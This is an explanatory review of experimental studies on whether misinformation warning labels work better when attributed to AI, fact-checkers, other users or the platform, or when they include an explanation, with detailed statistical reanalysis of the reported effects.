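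The connection to fact-checkers may not have helped with conservatives, since they thought fact-checkers were biased. An experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, described by the Institute for Public Relations, suggests that it could have hurt. In the experiment, 645 Americans read a post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then a correction attributed to human experts, AI, a crowd, or experts and AI working together. Participants' politics had less effect on how credible they found the correction when it was attributed to AI alone or a crowd than when it was attributed to experts. Adding experts to the AI brought the partisan bias back. An algorithm described without mentioning fact-checkers might therefore have done worse with Jia's liberals and better with the conservatives.

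### Four labellers and a wider range of topics

Benjamin Horne's *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* avoids that difficulty because its label simply named AI. It also covered topics beyond COVID-19 and added the platform itself as a fourth labeller. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Horne recruited 2,049 US adults who used Facebook or Twitter at least once a month. Each saw eight posts from a pool of 16 that fact-checkers had recently reviewed, half true and half false. The control group saw no labels, while the other groups saw warnings from AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform on the false posts.

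Participants rated how much they trusted the information in each post and how likely they would be to share it, both on five-point scales. Horne converted the ratings to numbers between −1 and +1, so each step is worth 0.5. The table gives each label's effect on ratings of false posts, adjusted for age, education, politics and other traits. The standard errors are all about 0.025.

| Label | Change in trust | Change in sharing intention |
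|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.160 | −0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.072 |
| Other users | −0.117 | −0.045 |
| The platform | −0.108 | −0.070 |

All four labels significantly reduced trust in false posts, and the AI label reduced it most. But the effects were small. The AI label lowered trust by about a third of a point on the five-point scale, which was about a fifteenth of a point more than the fact-checker label did. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.08, so it could be zero.

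Horne also compared every pair of groups. Five groups make ten pairs, and even if no pair truly differed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. To allow for this, Horne adjusted each p-value with a formula that gives the chance of at least one result that extreme in ten tests:

adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Before the adjustment, AI significantly beat the platform (p = 0.010) and other users (p = 0.043). Afterwards the values were 0.096 and 0.356, so neither lead was significant. AI's lead over fact-checkers was not significant even before the adjustment (p = 0.170). Someone interested only in AI's three comparisons with the other labels could use a milder correction, under which AI's lead over the platform would remain significant.

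The results for sharing are even closer. In the abstract, Horne says AI was "again the most effective", but in the regression the fact-checker and platform labels have slightly larger effects than the AI label. The three differ by at most 0.004, less than a fifth of a standard error, so it makes little sense to rank them. The community label was the only one without a significant effect on sharing (p = 0.071), but it did not differ significantly from any of the others.

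Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, also found a weak effect on sharing when they tested automated labels alone. They told 200 Americans that a computer program had checked the posts. Participants chose to share 3.8% of unlabelled false posts and 2.5% of those labelled "This post may be false", which was not a significant difference. The label did significantly reduce commenting, from 25% to 20%. When the label gave a post's rapid spread as the reason for the warning, sharing rose to 7.5%, so a signal that helps detect misinformation may also make a post more appealing to readers. The experiment had no human labeller, so it can't show whether naming a different source would have worked better.

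### People who distrust the news

AI's clearest success in Horne's experiment was with people who distrust news organisations, the group this argument is about. Before showing the posts, Horne asked participants about the competence, good intentions and integrity of news organisations, and scored each person's trust from −6 to +6. The median was −1, so at least half the sample leaned towards distrust.

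Among people with scores below zero, the AI label reduced trust in false posts by 0.471 standard deviations. The fact-checker label reduced it by 0.213 and the community label by 0.198, while the platform's label had no significant effect. The AI label's effect was significantly larger than each of the others (p < 0.01). Among people with scores of zero or above, all the labels worked and the AI label had no advantage.

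Horne also fitted a model in which each label's effect could rise or fall steadily with trust in the news. The estimates below, calculated from the model's coefficients at three levels of trust in the news, show the change in a person's total trust across four false posts, on a scale from −4 to +4.

| Trust in news organisations | AI | Fact-checkers | Other users | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
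| −4 | −0.56 | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| −1 (the median) | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| +2 | −0.62 | −0.73 | −0.65 | −0.73 |

The AI label's effect barely changes with trust in the news, while the other labels become much weaker as trust falls. The AI and fact-checker labels are equally effective at a trust score of about +0.5. The AI label's small overall lead therefore depends on who took part. In a country or age group that trusts its news media more, the fact-checker label could be the most effective.

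This evidence is stronger than the overall ranking, but not conclusive. Horne reports that trust in the news significantly altered the effect of the fact-checker label but not that of the AI label. Based on the published standard errors, the two slopes differ by about 2.2 standard errors. That difference would be significant if it were the only comparison, but probably not after correcting for all the others. Horne also could not assign people to distrust the news, so something else about those who do may explain why they responded to the AI label.

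People who distrusted social media companies responded less to every label, including the AI label, though they still responded somewhat more to the AI label than to the others. They may have assumed that the company ran the AI.

Political leaning mattered less than distrust of the news. Horne found no significant evidence that the labels' relative effects depended on political leaning. Conservatives did respond significantly more to the AI label than to the platform's, which had less than half the effect on them that it had on moderates and liberals. But only 418 participants were conservative, about 84 in each of the five groups, so the study could easily have missed other differences.

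Jia and Lee's 2022 survey, *Journalistic interventions matter*, asked for opinions about labels and found no such special role for algorithms among people who distrust the news. People with less trust in the news media gave lower ratings to both algorithmic and fact-checker labels, to almost exactly the same degree. They may respond to an algorithm's label without thinking highly of it, or their view of algorithms may have changed between that survey and Horne's experiment, when ChatGPT was new and much discussed. One of Horne's participants wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media".

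### Less partisan readers are not always better-informed readers

Several experiments support the idea that AI weakens partisan resistance, but they measure how people judge the fact-check rather than the false post. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, attributed fact-checking messages about COVID-19 to human experts, AI or a consensus of users. Partisans usually find a correction more credible when it helps their own party. This bias was significantly smaller for messages attributed to AI or users than for those attributed to experts.

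A smaller partisan bias doesn't necessarily mean that people believe fewer false posts. Suppose partisans rate an expert's correction at 5 for credibility when it helps their side and 3 when it hurts, but rate an AI's correction at 4 in both cases. The bias disappears, but average credibility stays the same because the AI's higher rating from one group offsets its lower rating from the other. The averages in Chung's experiment were similarly close, at 3.89 for AI and 3.86 for human experts. According to a University of Florida summary of later work by Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor, AI fact-checks may reduce partisan bias in how people read even if they can't directly change minds.

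Such a trade could still be worthwhile for a platform. Readers who would have accepted the expert's correction probably had little attachment to the false post, since it hurt their own side. A platform most needs to reach the readers who want the post to be true. An average over both groups can hide a gain among those readers, so Jia's separate results for politically aligned posts are especially useful.

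Another study found AI's advantage mainly among progressives, while the argument predicts it among conservatives. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal, with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. The posts covered climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. The researchers varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked a post, and whether the post came from a source with a high or low reputation.

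AI reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checkers did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the post's source. Thatcher's explanation is that conservatives trust people "because they're predictable, they're reliable, they're familiar", while progressives may trust the technology.

This doesn't match Jia's results, in which the algorithm's small leads over fact-checkers all came from conservatives. It also doesn't match a September 2025 experiment by Hegemann, in which AI reduced Republicans' engagement with misleading posts more than independent fact-checkers did. The Colorado team's split between progressives and conservatives may not be reliable, because its sample was small once divided by country, politics, type of fact-check and source. But Jia's differences between the algorithm and fact-checkers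 weren't significant. The studies give little reason to expect an algorithm's name to always work best on conservatives.

*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment with 291 Americans in which neither AI nor human fact-checkers were clearly trusted more overall. Participants tended to trust AI to scan posts for warning signs and people to piece together evidence. An algorithmic label may therefore be more convincing on a post with obvious signs of a hoax than on one where the truth depends on weighing several documents.

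### When the algorithm can be wrong

Jia and Horne both attributed labels to imaginary algorithms and put them only on posts that fact-checkers or health authorities had already established were false. This isolates the effect of the named source but leaves out the errors a real algorithm would make. If an algorithmic label persuades as well as a fact-checker label but is wrong more often, using it more widely could leave people worse informed.

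Recent AI systems do considerably better than the hesitant version of ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared AI ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's replies on X agreed with a human fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly rather than through X agreed with fact-checkers about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another.

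In a study of 1,592 Americans, the same researchers then showed some participants AI fact-checks. The checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This supports the claim that AI can do as well, but the comparison is between separate experiments with different posts and participants. The AI checks also gave reasons for their answers, so we can't attribute the result to the named source alone.

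Readers do not reliably notice when AI is wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that could search the web. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the check. When a chatbot correctly called a false headline false, trust fell by an average of 0.78 in one experiment and 0.85 in the other. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02. The wrong verdicts lowered trust at least as much as the correct ones, probably in part because people had trusted the true headlines more to begin with.

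## The case that other users can do the job

Readers may accept a correction more readily from other users than from fact-checkers or algorithms, because other users are more like them. Someone who sees fact-checkers as part of a media elite would find it harder to say that about the people in their own feed. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that community notes may persuade people who have given up on traditional news outlets, because the notes seem to come from like-minded people rather than an authority.

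People also tend to assume that if many others believe something, it is probably true (the bandwagon heuristic). Neo (2018) argues in *The Limits of Online Consensus Effects* that this deference may have limits when people judge factual corrections. But agreement should count for more when it crosses party lines. If liberals and conservatives who rarely agree both call a conservative candidate's post false, a conservative reader can't blame the verdict on liberal bias. X's bridging algorithm checks for this kind of agreement before it displays a note. Chung's experiment, described by the Institute for Public Relations, gives the idea some support, because it found weaker partisan bias towards crowd corrections.

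The obvious worry is that nobody knows who these users are. In *Combating Fake News on Social Media with Source Ratings*, Kim, Moravec and Dennis (2019) argue that readers will see users' ratings as more emotional than experts' ratings. A traveller who was at the flooded airport could say whether the photograph was genuine, but most people who rate the post can only say whether it fits what they already think. People who rate things online also tend to be either very happy or very angry. As they predicted, participants in their first experiment placed experts' ratings significantly closer than users' ratings to the cognitive end of a scale from −5 (emotional) to +5 (cognitive).

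*Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which ordinary people's accuracy ratings correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings. One study reached a less favorable conclusion about crowds, but it sorted posts into true and false. When researchers average scores on a scale instead, small crowds match or beat a single professional in that study's data too. Matching a single professional is a modest standard, because professionals don't always agree. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes one such benchmark, based on how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others.

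### Star ratings for news outlets

Celadin and colleagues tested whether people respond to a crowd's ratings as they do to experts' ratings. They showed Americans 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts and asked how likely they would be to share each one. Half the headlines were true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Democrats and Republicans. A control group saw no ratings. For everyone else, half the headlines carried a rating of the news outlet, from one to five stars. The researchers told some of these participants that the ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers, and the others that they came from 970 laypeople. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,627 participants.

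The table shows the changes in intended sharing and in sharing discernment compared with the control group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Fact-checkers' stars | Laypeople's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of false headlines with stars | −0.084 | −0.042 |
| Sharing of false headlines without stars | −0.064 | −0.035 |
| Discernment, headlines with stars | +0.090 | +0.052 |
| Discernment, headlines without stars | +0.045 | +0.033 |

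Participants answered on a six-point scale with steps of 0.2. Fact-checkers' stars reduced intended sharing of false headlines by about two-fifths of a step, and laypeople's stars reduced it by about a fifth. Both reductions were significant, and so was the difference between them (p = 0.012). Neither set of stars significantly changed intended sharing of true headlines.

This is one of the clearest results favoring fact-checkers over ordinary people, but the named source may not fully explain it. Each group of participants saw the star ratings that its named raters had actually given. If fact-checkers gave a hoax site one star and laypeople gave it two, participants in the fact-checker group saw a harsher rating as well as a more expert source. A platform can use the experiment to judge which rating system would reduce sharing more, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name.

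Sharing also fell for false headlines that had no stars. In the fact-checker group, this fall was three-quarters as large as the fall for rated false headlines. Celadin and colleagues think that seeing some ratings prompted people to consider the quality of every source. The gap between the fact-checker and layperson groups was not significant for unrated headlines.

Fact-checkers' ratings improved discernment significantly more for headlines that matched participants' politics than for those that didn't, so there is little sign here that partisans resist experts most when a headline suits their side. Participants' own party made no significant difference to the effect of either set of ratings.

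Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the named source more cleanly by keeping the star ratings the same and changing only where they supposedly came from. They showed 590 US adults eight invented headlines about abortion from made-up outlets. The first two had no rating, and the other six had outlet ratings of 4.9, 2.6 or 1.1 stars. They told one group that experts had rated the outlet's articles, another that users had rated its articles, and a third that users had rated the outlet itself.

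High ratings made little difference, whoever had given them. Low ratings made headlines less believable whether they came from experts, users who had rated individual articles, or users who had rated the outlet, but the effect was significantly weaker for the last group. The difference between experts and users who had rated individual articles was not significant (p is about 0.09). A second experiment, with 299 people, found an even smaller difference between those two groups (p is about 0.42) and no significant effect from users' ratings of the outlet. Celadin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fact-checkers' ratings have more effect than laypeople's, but the statistical tests support that only for users' ratings of a whole outlet.

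A crowd may therefore be more persuasive if readers think it has examined something specific. Kim and colleagues compare users' ratings of an outlet to an opinion poll, which makes those ratings similar to Yaqub's label about "a majority of Americans". Participants considered the two kinds of user rating equally emotional, so perceived emotion doesn't explain the difference between them.

Experts could still have an advantage that these experiments were too small to confirm, since the second had only about 100 people per group. The experiments also can't show whether the ratings helped people tell true headlines from false ones, because every headline was invented. A difference of one standard deviation in how well a headline fitted readers' existing views changed how believable they found it about as much as a low rating from experts or from users who had rated articles.

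### Labels on AI-made images

Weikmann and colleagues compared readers with fact-checkers on individual posts. In April 2025 they showed each of 1,018 people, a representative sample of the Dutch population, one post with a fake photograph generated by Grok. Five of the ten images exaggerated the effects of climate change, such as an image of the Frisian Islands under water. The other five supported false claims about immigration, such as an image of refugees pitching tents in a public park.

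A control group saw no label. The other groups saw a label that read "Made with AI", "Flagged by independent fact-checkers" or "Readers added context". Each label had nearly the same short message below it, which named the source, said that AI had created the photograph and called the claim misleading. The readers' version gave no more explanation than the others, so it was a community label, although Weikmann and colleagues call it a community note.

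The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7.

| Label | Credibility of the image | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Readers | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The researchers tested whether the four averages differed and found no significant result for credibility (p = 0.069) or belief (p = 0.14). They concluded that the labels were ineffective overall, but the labels probably had a small effect. A test for any difference among four groups is less sensitive than a direct comparison between labelled and unlabelled posts. If the groups were about equal in size, labelled posts averaged 0.29 lower on credibility and 0.31 lower on belief than unlabelled posts, and both differences are more than two standard errors from zero.

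The experiment gives much less reason to rank the labels, because the readers' label lowered credibility by 0.13 more than the fact-checkers' label, which is less than one standard error. This is still a better result for other users than in Jia and Horne's experiments, where the community label tended to do worse than the others.

The readers' label did best on immigration. Belief in the false claims was 2.56 with that label and 3.31 with no label, a significant difference (p = 0.02, corrected for comparisons between the groups but not for analysing the two topics separately). No other pair of groups differed significantly, so the readers' label was not clearly more effective than the fact-checkers' label here either. On climate change, no label had a significant effect.

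The readers' label on the immigration post reduced the image's credibility more among people with stronger anti-immigration views, who had the most reason to want the post to be true, and more among people with less trust in fact-checkers. This pattern fits the argument for peers. However, the results came from about 130 people per group and were among many that the researchers tested, so they need repeating.

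It is also unclear why the label worked on them. Before the experiment, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "If many other people believe that information is true, it is probably true". Those who agreed more did not respond more strongly to the readers' label. Many participants may not have noticed whose judgement the label gave. Being shown the fact-checkers' label accounted for 24% of the variation in whether people later reported seeing it, compared with 5% for the readers' label.

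None of these experiments told participants that the crowd included people from both political sides. X introduces its notes with "Readers added context," which doesn't tell readers that a note needs approval from people who usually disagree. This requirement may help X choose better notes, but it can't reassure readers who don't know about it.

### A reply from one user

On most platforms, a user's correction is just a comment under the post. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested such comments on 3,000 people, 1,000 each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In March 2021 they showed each person nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no corrections. Another saw a short user comment under four of the false posts, saying the claim was wrong. A third group saw the same kind of comment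 with a link to a news organisation's fact-check and a preview showing the organisation's name and the headline.

Participants rated accuracy and willingness to share from 0 to 3. The table shows how much each kind of comment changed these ratings, with the percentage change in brackets.

| Country | Accuracy, comment only | Accuracy, comment with link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment with link |
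|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 (−1.2%) | −0.07 (−8.2%) | −0.01 (−1.8%) | −0.04 (−8.4%) |
| Brazil | −0.08 (−5.7%) | −0.10 (−6.9%) | −0.11 (−11.2%) | −0.07 (−7.4%) |
| India | −0.08 (−5.0%) | −0.16 (−10.8%) | −0.07 (−5.7%) | −0.17 (−11.6%) |

Only the two effects of comments with links in India were significant. With a different statistical model, three of the four effects in Brazil were also significant, but no larger. The differences between countries were not significant, and the posts varied by country. British participants also had less false belief to correct, since their average accuracy rating without a correction was about 0.85, compared with nearly 1.5 in Brazil and India.

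Adding a link to a fact-check didn't help much. Across all three countries, comments with links reduced perceived accuracy by 0.05 more than comments without them (p = 0.10), and sharing by 0.03 more (p = 0.45). If readers had dismissed the user as unqualified, a link to the BBC or Reuters should have made a bigger difference. But participants couldn't open the links, so they never saw the evidence behind the headline.

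Earlier evidence on single users is mixed. In the experiment by Vraga and Bode that Jia and Lee cited, an expert's correction worked but a user's did not. Altay and colleagues cite a later study by the same pair in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

A comment from one user shows that one person disagrees with the post, and readers can see it as just one side of an argument. A community label implies that several people reached the same verdict, and the platform displays it prominently as part of the post. Altay and colleagues make a similar distinction and expect systems such as Community Notes to have more effect than ordinary comments. The small effects of comments are therefore weak evidence against community labels, though they do suggest that platforms can't leave correction to whoever replies.

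### When other users disagree with an AI or an expert

*When Machine and Bandwagon Heuristics Compete* (Banas and colleagues, 2022) deals with conflicts between AI and crowd fact-checks, such as when commenters call a post true and an AI calls it false. Weikmann and colleagues cite it as finding that people accept a crowd's fact-check more readily when it triggers the bandwagon heuristic. Their own Dutch participants did not show this pattern.

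Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, used real verdicts from other people and from a real AI. In their first experiment, 538 US workers on Mechanical Turk each judged ten short news stories about COVID-19. For each story, they gave an initial verdict, saw what earlier participants had decided, then gave a final verdict and said how likely they would be to share the story. Some never saw the AI's verdict, some saw it at the start and others saw it alongside the earlier participants' verdicts. The AI was right about 75% of the stories, but participants didn't know that.

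The AI still influenced participants' judgments when they also saw other people's opinions. Its correct verdicts raised their final accuracy by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and its incorrect verdicts lowered it. Participants who initially disagreed with the AI were more likely to adopt its view if they then saw its verdict, even when most earlier participants also disagreed with it. This still happened when the participant and the majority were both right and the AI was wrong. However, the AI's verdicts did not significantly change how willing people were to share true or false stories.

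A second experiment, with 1,098 people, included groups who saw no verdicts from others. When the AI was right and participants saw its verdict before making a judgement, it raised accuracy by 0.27 standard deviations among people who also saw others' verdicts and 0.24 among those who did not. When the AI's verdict came after an initial judgement, the gains were 0.24 with others' verdicts and 0.34 without. Lu and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, but they ran those tests on 1,000 simulated resamples of their data, and with that many resamples even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The confidence intervals from the actual participants overlap, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that seeing others' verdicts strengthens or weakens an AI's influence.

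These crowds were also a poor match for Community Notes. Participants had not researched the stories, and each one saw the earlier verdicts before giving a final answer, so ten matching verdicts could include several from people who had followed the first few. Without the AI, people who saw others' verdicts tended to be less accurate than people who judged alone, possibly because those verdicts were often wrong.

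In their 2025 experiments, Lu and colleagues added verdicts from a supposed expert, which they had invented and made wrong half the time. Participants rated health headlines that people in a pilot study had judged correctly only 50–60% of the time. They saw verdicts from three, five or seven earlier participants, then the expert's verdict, marked with a graduation cap. Some participants also saw an AI's verdict. The main stages of the three experiments had 201, 208 and 373 participants.

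In the first experiment, the expert supposedly claimed health expertise, while in the second the researchers said they had checked the expert's qualifications. The AI was always right in both experiments. The third experiment again used self-described experts, but its AIs were right 80% or 55% of the time.

The table converts the published regression results into odds. A figure of 2 means that the odds of a correct answer doubled.

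| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of peers who were right, compared with no correct majority | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| An expert who was right, compared with one who was wrong | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| An AI that was right, compared with no AI | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

These figures exaggerate the influence of peers, which appears to be by far the largest. Headlines that most earlier participants got right were often easier, so the next person would have been more likely to get them right anyway. The researchers made the expert's verdicts right or wrong regardless of the headline's difficulty, so the expert's influence isn't exaggerated in this way. Participants also saw answers from several peers but only one expert.

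The comparison between the AI and the expert is fairer, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the AI had more influence. If anything, the table understates the AI's lead, because replacing a wrong expert verdict with a right one should matter more than adding a right AI verdict where there was none. However, the expert was wrong half the time, and participants who recognised some of those mistakes may have stopped listening. The expert had more influence when their qualifications had been checked, but not enough to overtake the AI. In the third experiment, a wrong AI verdict cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half.

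Participants also gave their peers less weight when the AI agreed with those peers. In the first experiment, a correct majority of peers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 7 without the AI's agreement and by about 3.5 with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected their peers of following the AI. The suspicion was reasonable, because the peers had also seen the AI's verdicts and their majority was right more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

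## The case that the explanation matters more than the name

If the label on the airport photograph reads only "False", readers have to trust whoever applied it. Adding that the photograph shows a different airport in 2017 gives them something to compare with the picture and a true account to replace the false one. According to this argument, almost any clear warning makes people believe a false post somewhat less, a reason lowers belief further, and the name on the label matters little.

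Few researchers dispute that warnings and corrections help. Earlier work, as He and colleagues summarize it, shows that they typically reduce belief and intended sharing, if sometimes modestly, and that the design of a fact-check plays only a small part. All four of Horne's labels reduced trust in false posts. A name may not be necessary, since the human-written fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues tested did well without naming any fact-checker. Researchers disagree about whether a platform gains more by adding a reason or by choosing a more trusted name.

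### Labels and notes in one experiment

The main evidence comes from Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. Between April and June 2023 they showed 1,810 Americans, split about evenly between supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 36 real posts from X with the authors' names removed. Half the posts were misleading. A third favoured Republicans, a third Democrats and a third neither side.

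One group saw only the posts. A second saw a label on each misleading post saying that expert fact-checkers had categorised it as misleading, and a third saw a similar label naming community fact-checkers. The fourth saw real community notes, which explained what was wrong with each post. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how trustworthy they found each fact-check. The researchers converted the seven-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals about 17 points, where a point is 0.01.

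The table gives average trust in the fact-check, then the change in perceived misleadingness compared with the group that saw no labels. The last column combines the two changes into a gain in discernment.

| On misleading posts | Trust (0 to 1) | Misleading posts | Other posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker label | 0.59 | +7.1 | −5.2 | +6.1 |
| Community label | 0.57 | +6.0 | −5.1 | +5.5 |
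| Community note | 0.63 | +9.6 | −3.2 | +6.4 |

In a regression that controlled for participants' politics and the posts' slant, naming other users instead of experts lowered trust by 1.3 points. Replacing the fact-checker label with a community note raised trust by 4.8 points. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that people trusted the notes more because of the explanation, since naming users seemed to lower trust slightly on its own.

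The 1.3-point difference is much less certain than the 4.8-point one. The researchers assigned people, not individual ratings, to groups, and each person rated up to 18 fact-checks. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the gap between two groups of 449 would be 0.2 × √(2/449) = 0.013, or 1.3 points, as large as the gap itself. The published 95% interval, from −2.0 to −0.6, is far narrower than that standard error implies. Drolsbach and colleagues report that their findings survived a check that allowed for repeated ratings from the same person, which is more plausible for the 4.8 points than for the 1.3. This uncertainty hardly affects the argument, since people may have trusted the two names equally.

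The results by candidate are stronger evidence. Trump supporters, who might be expected to care most about who did the checking, responded equally to the fact-checker and community labels and more strongly to the note, which gave an explanation. Among them, each label raised the perceived misleadingness of misleading posts by 5.5 points, and the note raised it by 8.1. Among Biden supporters, the increases were 8.5 points for the fact-checker label, 6.4 for the community label and 11.0 for the note.

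Notes also helped on posts that suited the reader's own side, where it is hard to persuade people with a correction. Replacing a fact-checker label with a note raised ratings of how misleading these posts were by another 2.4 points among Biden supporters and 4.5 among Trump supporters. On neutral posts, the increases were 4.5 and 4.4 points. The switch made no significant difference on posts that suited the other side, perhaps because people were already inclined to reject them. But people who said they seldom relied on fact-checks trusted the notes no more than the bare fact-checker label.

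### Why the notes' lead disappears in the last column

Notes beat fact-checker labels by 2.5 points on misleading posts but by only 0.3 on discernment, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.33). The reason is that labels also changed how people saw unlabeled posts. Participants who saw bare labels took a missing label as a sign that a post was sound, and those who saw notes did so less.

In this experiment the inference was correct, because every misleading post carried a fact-check. It would often be wrong on X, where few of the posts that users question carry a visible note, and readers who treat unlabelled posts as checked will believe more false ones. The inference therefore raises the discernment score for bare labels but would probably do harm on a real platform, so the notes may have a larger practical advantage than the score suggests.

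Another problem is that the notes added an explanation but left out the labels' explicit warning that fact-checkers had categorised the post as misleading. Drolsbach and colleagues ran a second experiment with 675 people to separate the effects of these two differences. Half saw the notes as before, and half saw the same notes with the community label.

Adding the label left average trust unchanged, but trust fell by 2.6 points among Biden supporters and rose by 2.5 among Trump supporters. With the label, participants also rated misleading posts another 2.0 points more misleading. The researchers combined the two experiments to compare a community label alone with the same label plus an explanation. The explanation added 5.5 points on misleading posts and 2.5 points to discernment. These are the best estimates of the explanation's effect because the named labeller and the warning stay the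 same, though they compare participants from separate experiments.

### The missing expert-written note

An experiment would need four kinds of fact-check to fully separate the name from the explanation, but Drolsbach and colleagues used three. The figures are average trust ratings.

| Named source | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert fact-checkers | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Other users | 0.57 | 0.63 |

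The left-hand column shows the effect of the named source without an explanation, and the bottom row shows the effect of adding an explanation when the source is other users. The 4.8-point gain comes from comparing two diagonal cells, experts without an explanation and other users with one. Nobody in the study saw an explanation from experts.

If the two effects add up, an explanation adds about 0.06 and an expert-written note would score about 0.65, slightly above the community note. But the effects may not add up, and the experiment is also compatible with other scores. The score could be 0.70 if the writer's expertise counts for more in a note, which makes several statements, than in a bare label, which makes one. It could be about 0.63 if people judge the reasons for themselves and stop caring who wrote them, or 0.60 if some readers resent being lectured by experts.

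The results support the claim that adding a reason to a community label does more than changing the name on a bare label. They don't show that the name stops mattering once readers have a reason, or that people prefer explanations from other users. Professional fact-checkers also write explanations, often whole articles, but the experiment represented their work with a one-line summary. The users' notes, meanwhile, were a favourable selection, because X's bridging algorithm had already approved all of them. A platform choosing between users and fact-checkers needs to know what would happen if both gave explanations.

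In experiments by Weikmann and colleagues and by Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023), each source had its own message, and the messages worked almost equally well on average whether they named AI or human experts. Neither study compared these messages with bare labels, so they can't show whether the messages made the name matter less.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, came closer to the full design by varying the kind of explanation as well as the named source. This is the experiment with 291 Americans in which neither human nor AI fact-checkers were clearly trusted more. The fact-checker either looked for corroborating evidence, looked for typical features of fake news, or gave no account of its method. People understood the evidence-based approach better than the feature-based one, but it also made them more likely to think that an algorithm lacks human judgement.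 An explanation that helps a human fact-checker might therefore help an AI one less.

However, Liao and colleagues had only about 48 people in each of their six groups. They would have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation helps one source more than the other only if the two gains differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is several times the size of most effects in this field. They also measured trust in the fact-checker, whereas the argument is ultimately about belief in the post.

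### Finding no difference and showing that there is none

Supporters of this position could point first to *Checking the fact-checkers* (2025), by Liu, Qi and colleagues. In an online experiment, 859 Americans saw fact-checks from FactCheck.org, Birdwatch (now Community Notes), AI, news media or social media. According to the findings appendix to *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), every kind of fact-check worked to some extent. Professional fact-checkers and community notes did not differ significantly in their effect, and participants found AI about as credible as either.

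This fits the idea that the name matters little, but the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. If Liu and colleagues divided their participants evenly among the five sources, each group had about 172 people, and the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 0.21 standard deviations in each direction. In Horne's experiment, the fact-checker label's entire effect on people who distrusted the news was also 0.21 standard deviations. Liu's comparison could therefore easily miss a substantial difference between sources.

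To show that two names work equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decide on the smallest gap that would matter, such as 0.1 standard deviations. They then calculate a confidence interval for the gap, usually at the 90% level, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1. An interval from −0.05 to +0.08 would pass, but one from −0.15 to +0.20 would fail, even though it includes zero and an ordinary test would find no significant difference. If the two names have the same effect, researchers need about 1,700 people per name for an 80% chance of passing, roughly ten times as many as Liu and colleagues had.

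The larger experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues comes closer to showing that labels naming experts and labels naming other users produce similar trust when neither gives a reason. Suppose a platform would ignore any gap in trust of less than three points. The published interval for the gap between these two labels, −2.0 to −0.6, lies well inside that range. With the more cautious standard error of 1.3 points, the 90% interval is about −3.4 to +0.8, which extends slightly beyond it. The two labels probably produce similar trust, but the evidence doesn't quite establish this.

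There is also some evidence that people don't find all sources equally credible. Brandtzaeg and colleagues describe a German study by Primig (2022) in which 123 Facebook users assessed fact-checks from the news agency dpa, the newsroom Correctiv and an invented "Facebook Community". They rated the community least credible. The sample is small, and an invented group is at a disadvantage against two well-known organisations, but the result suggests that the source can matter as well as the message.

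### Explaining the system instead of the post

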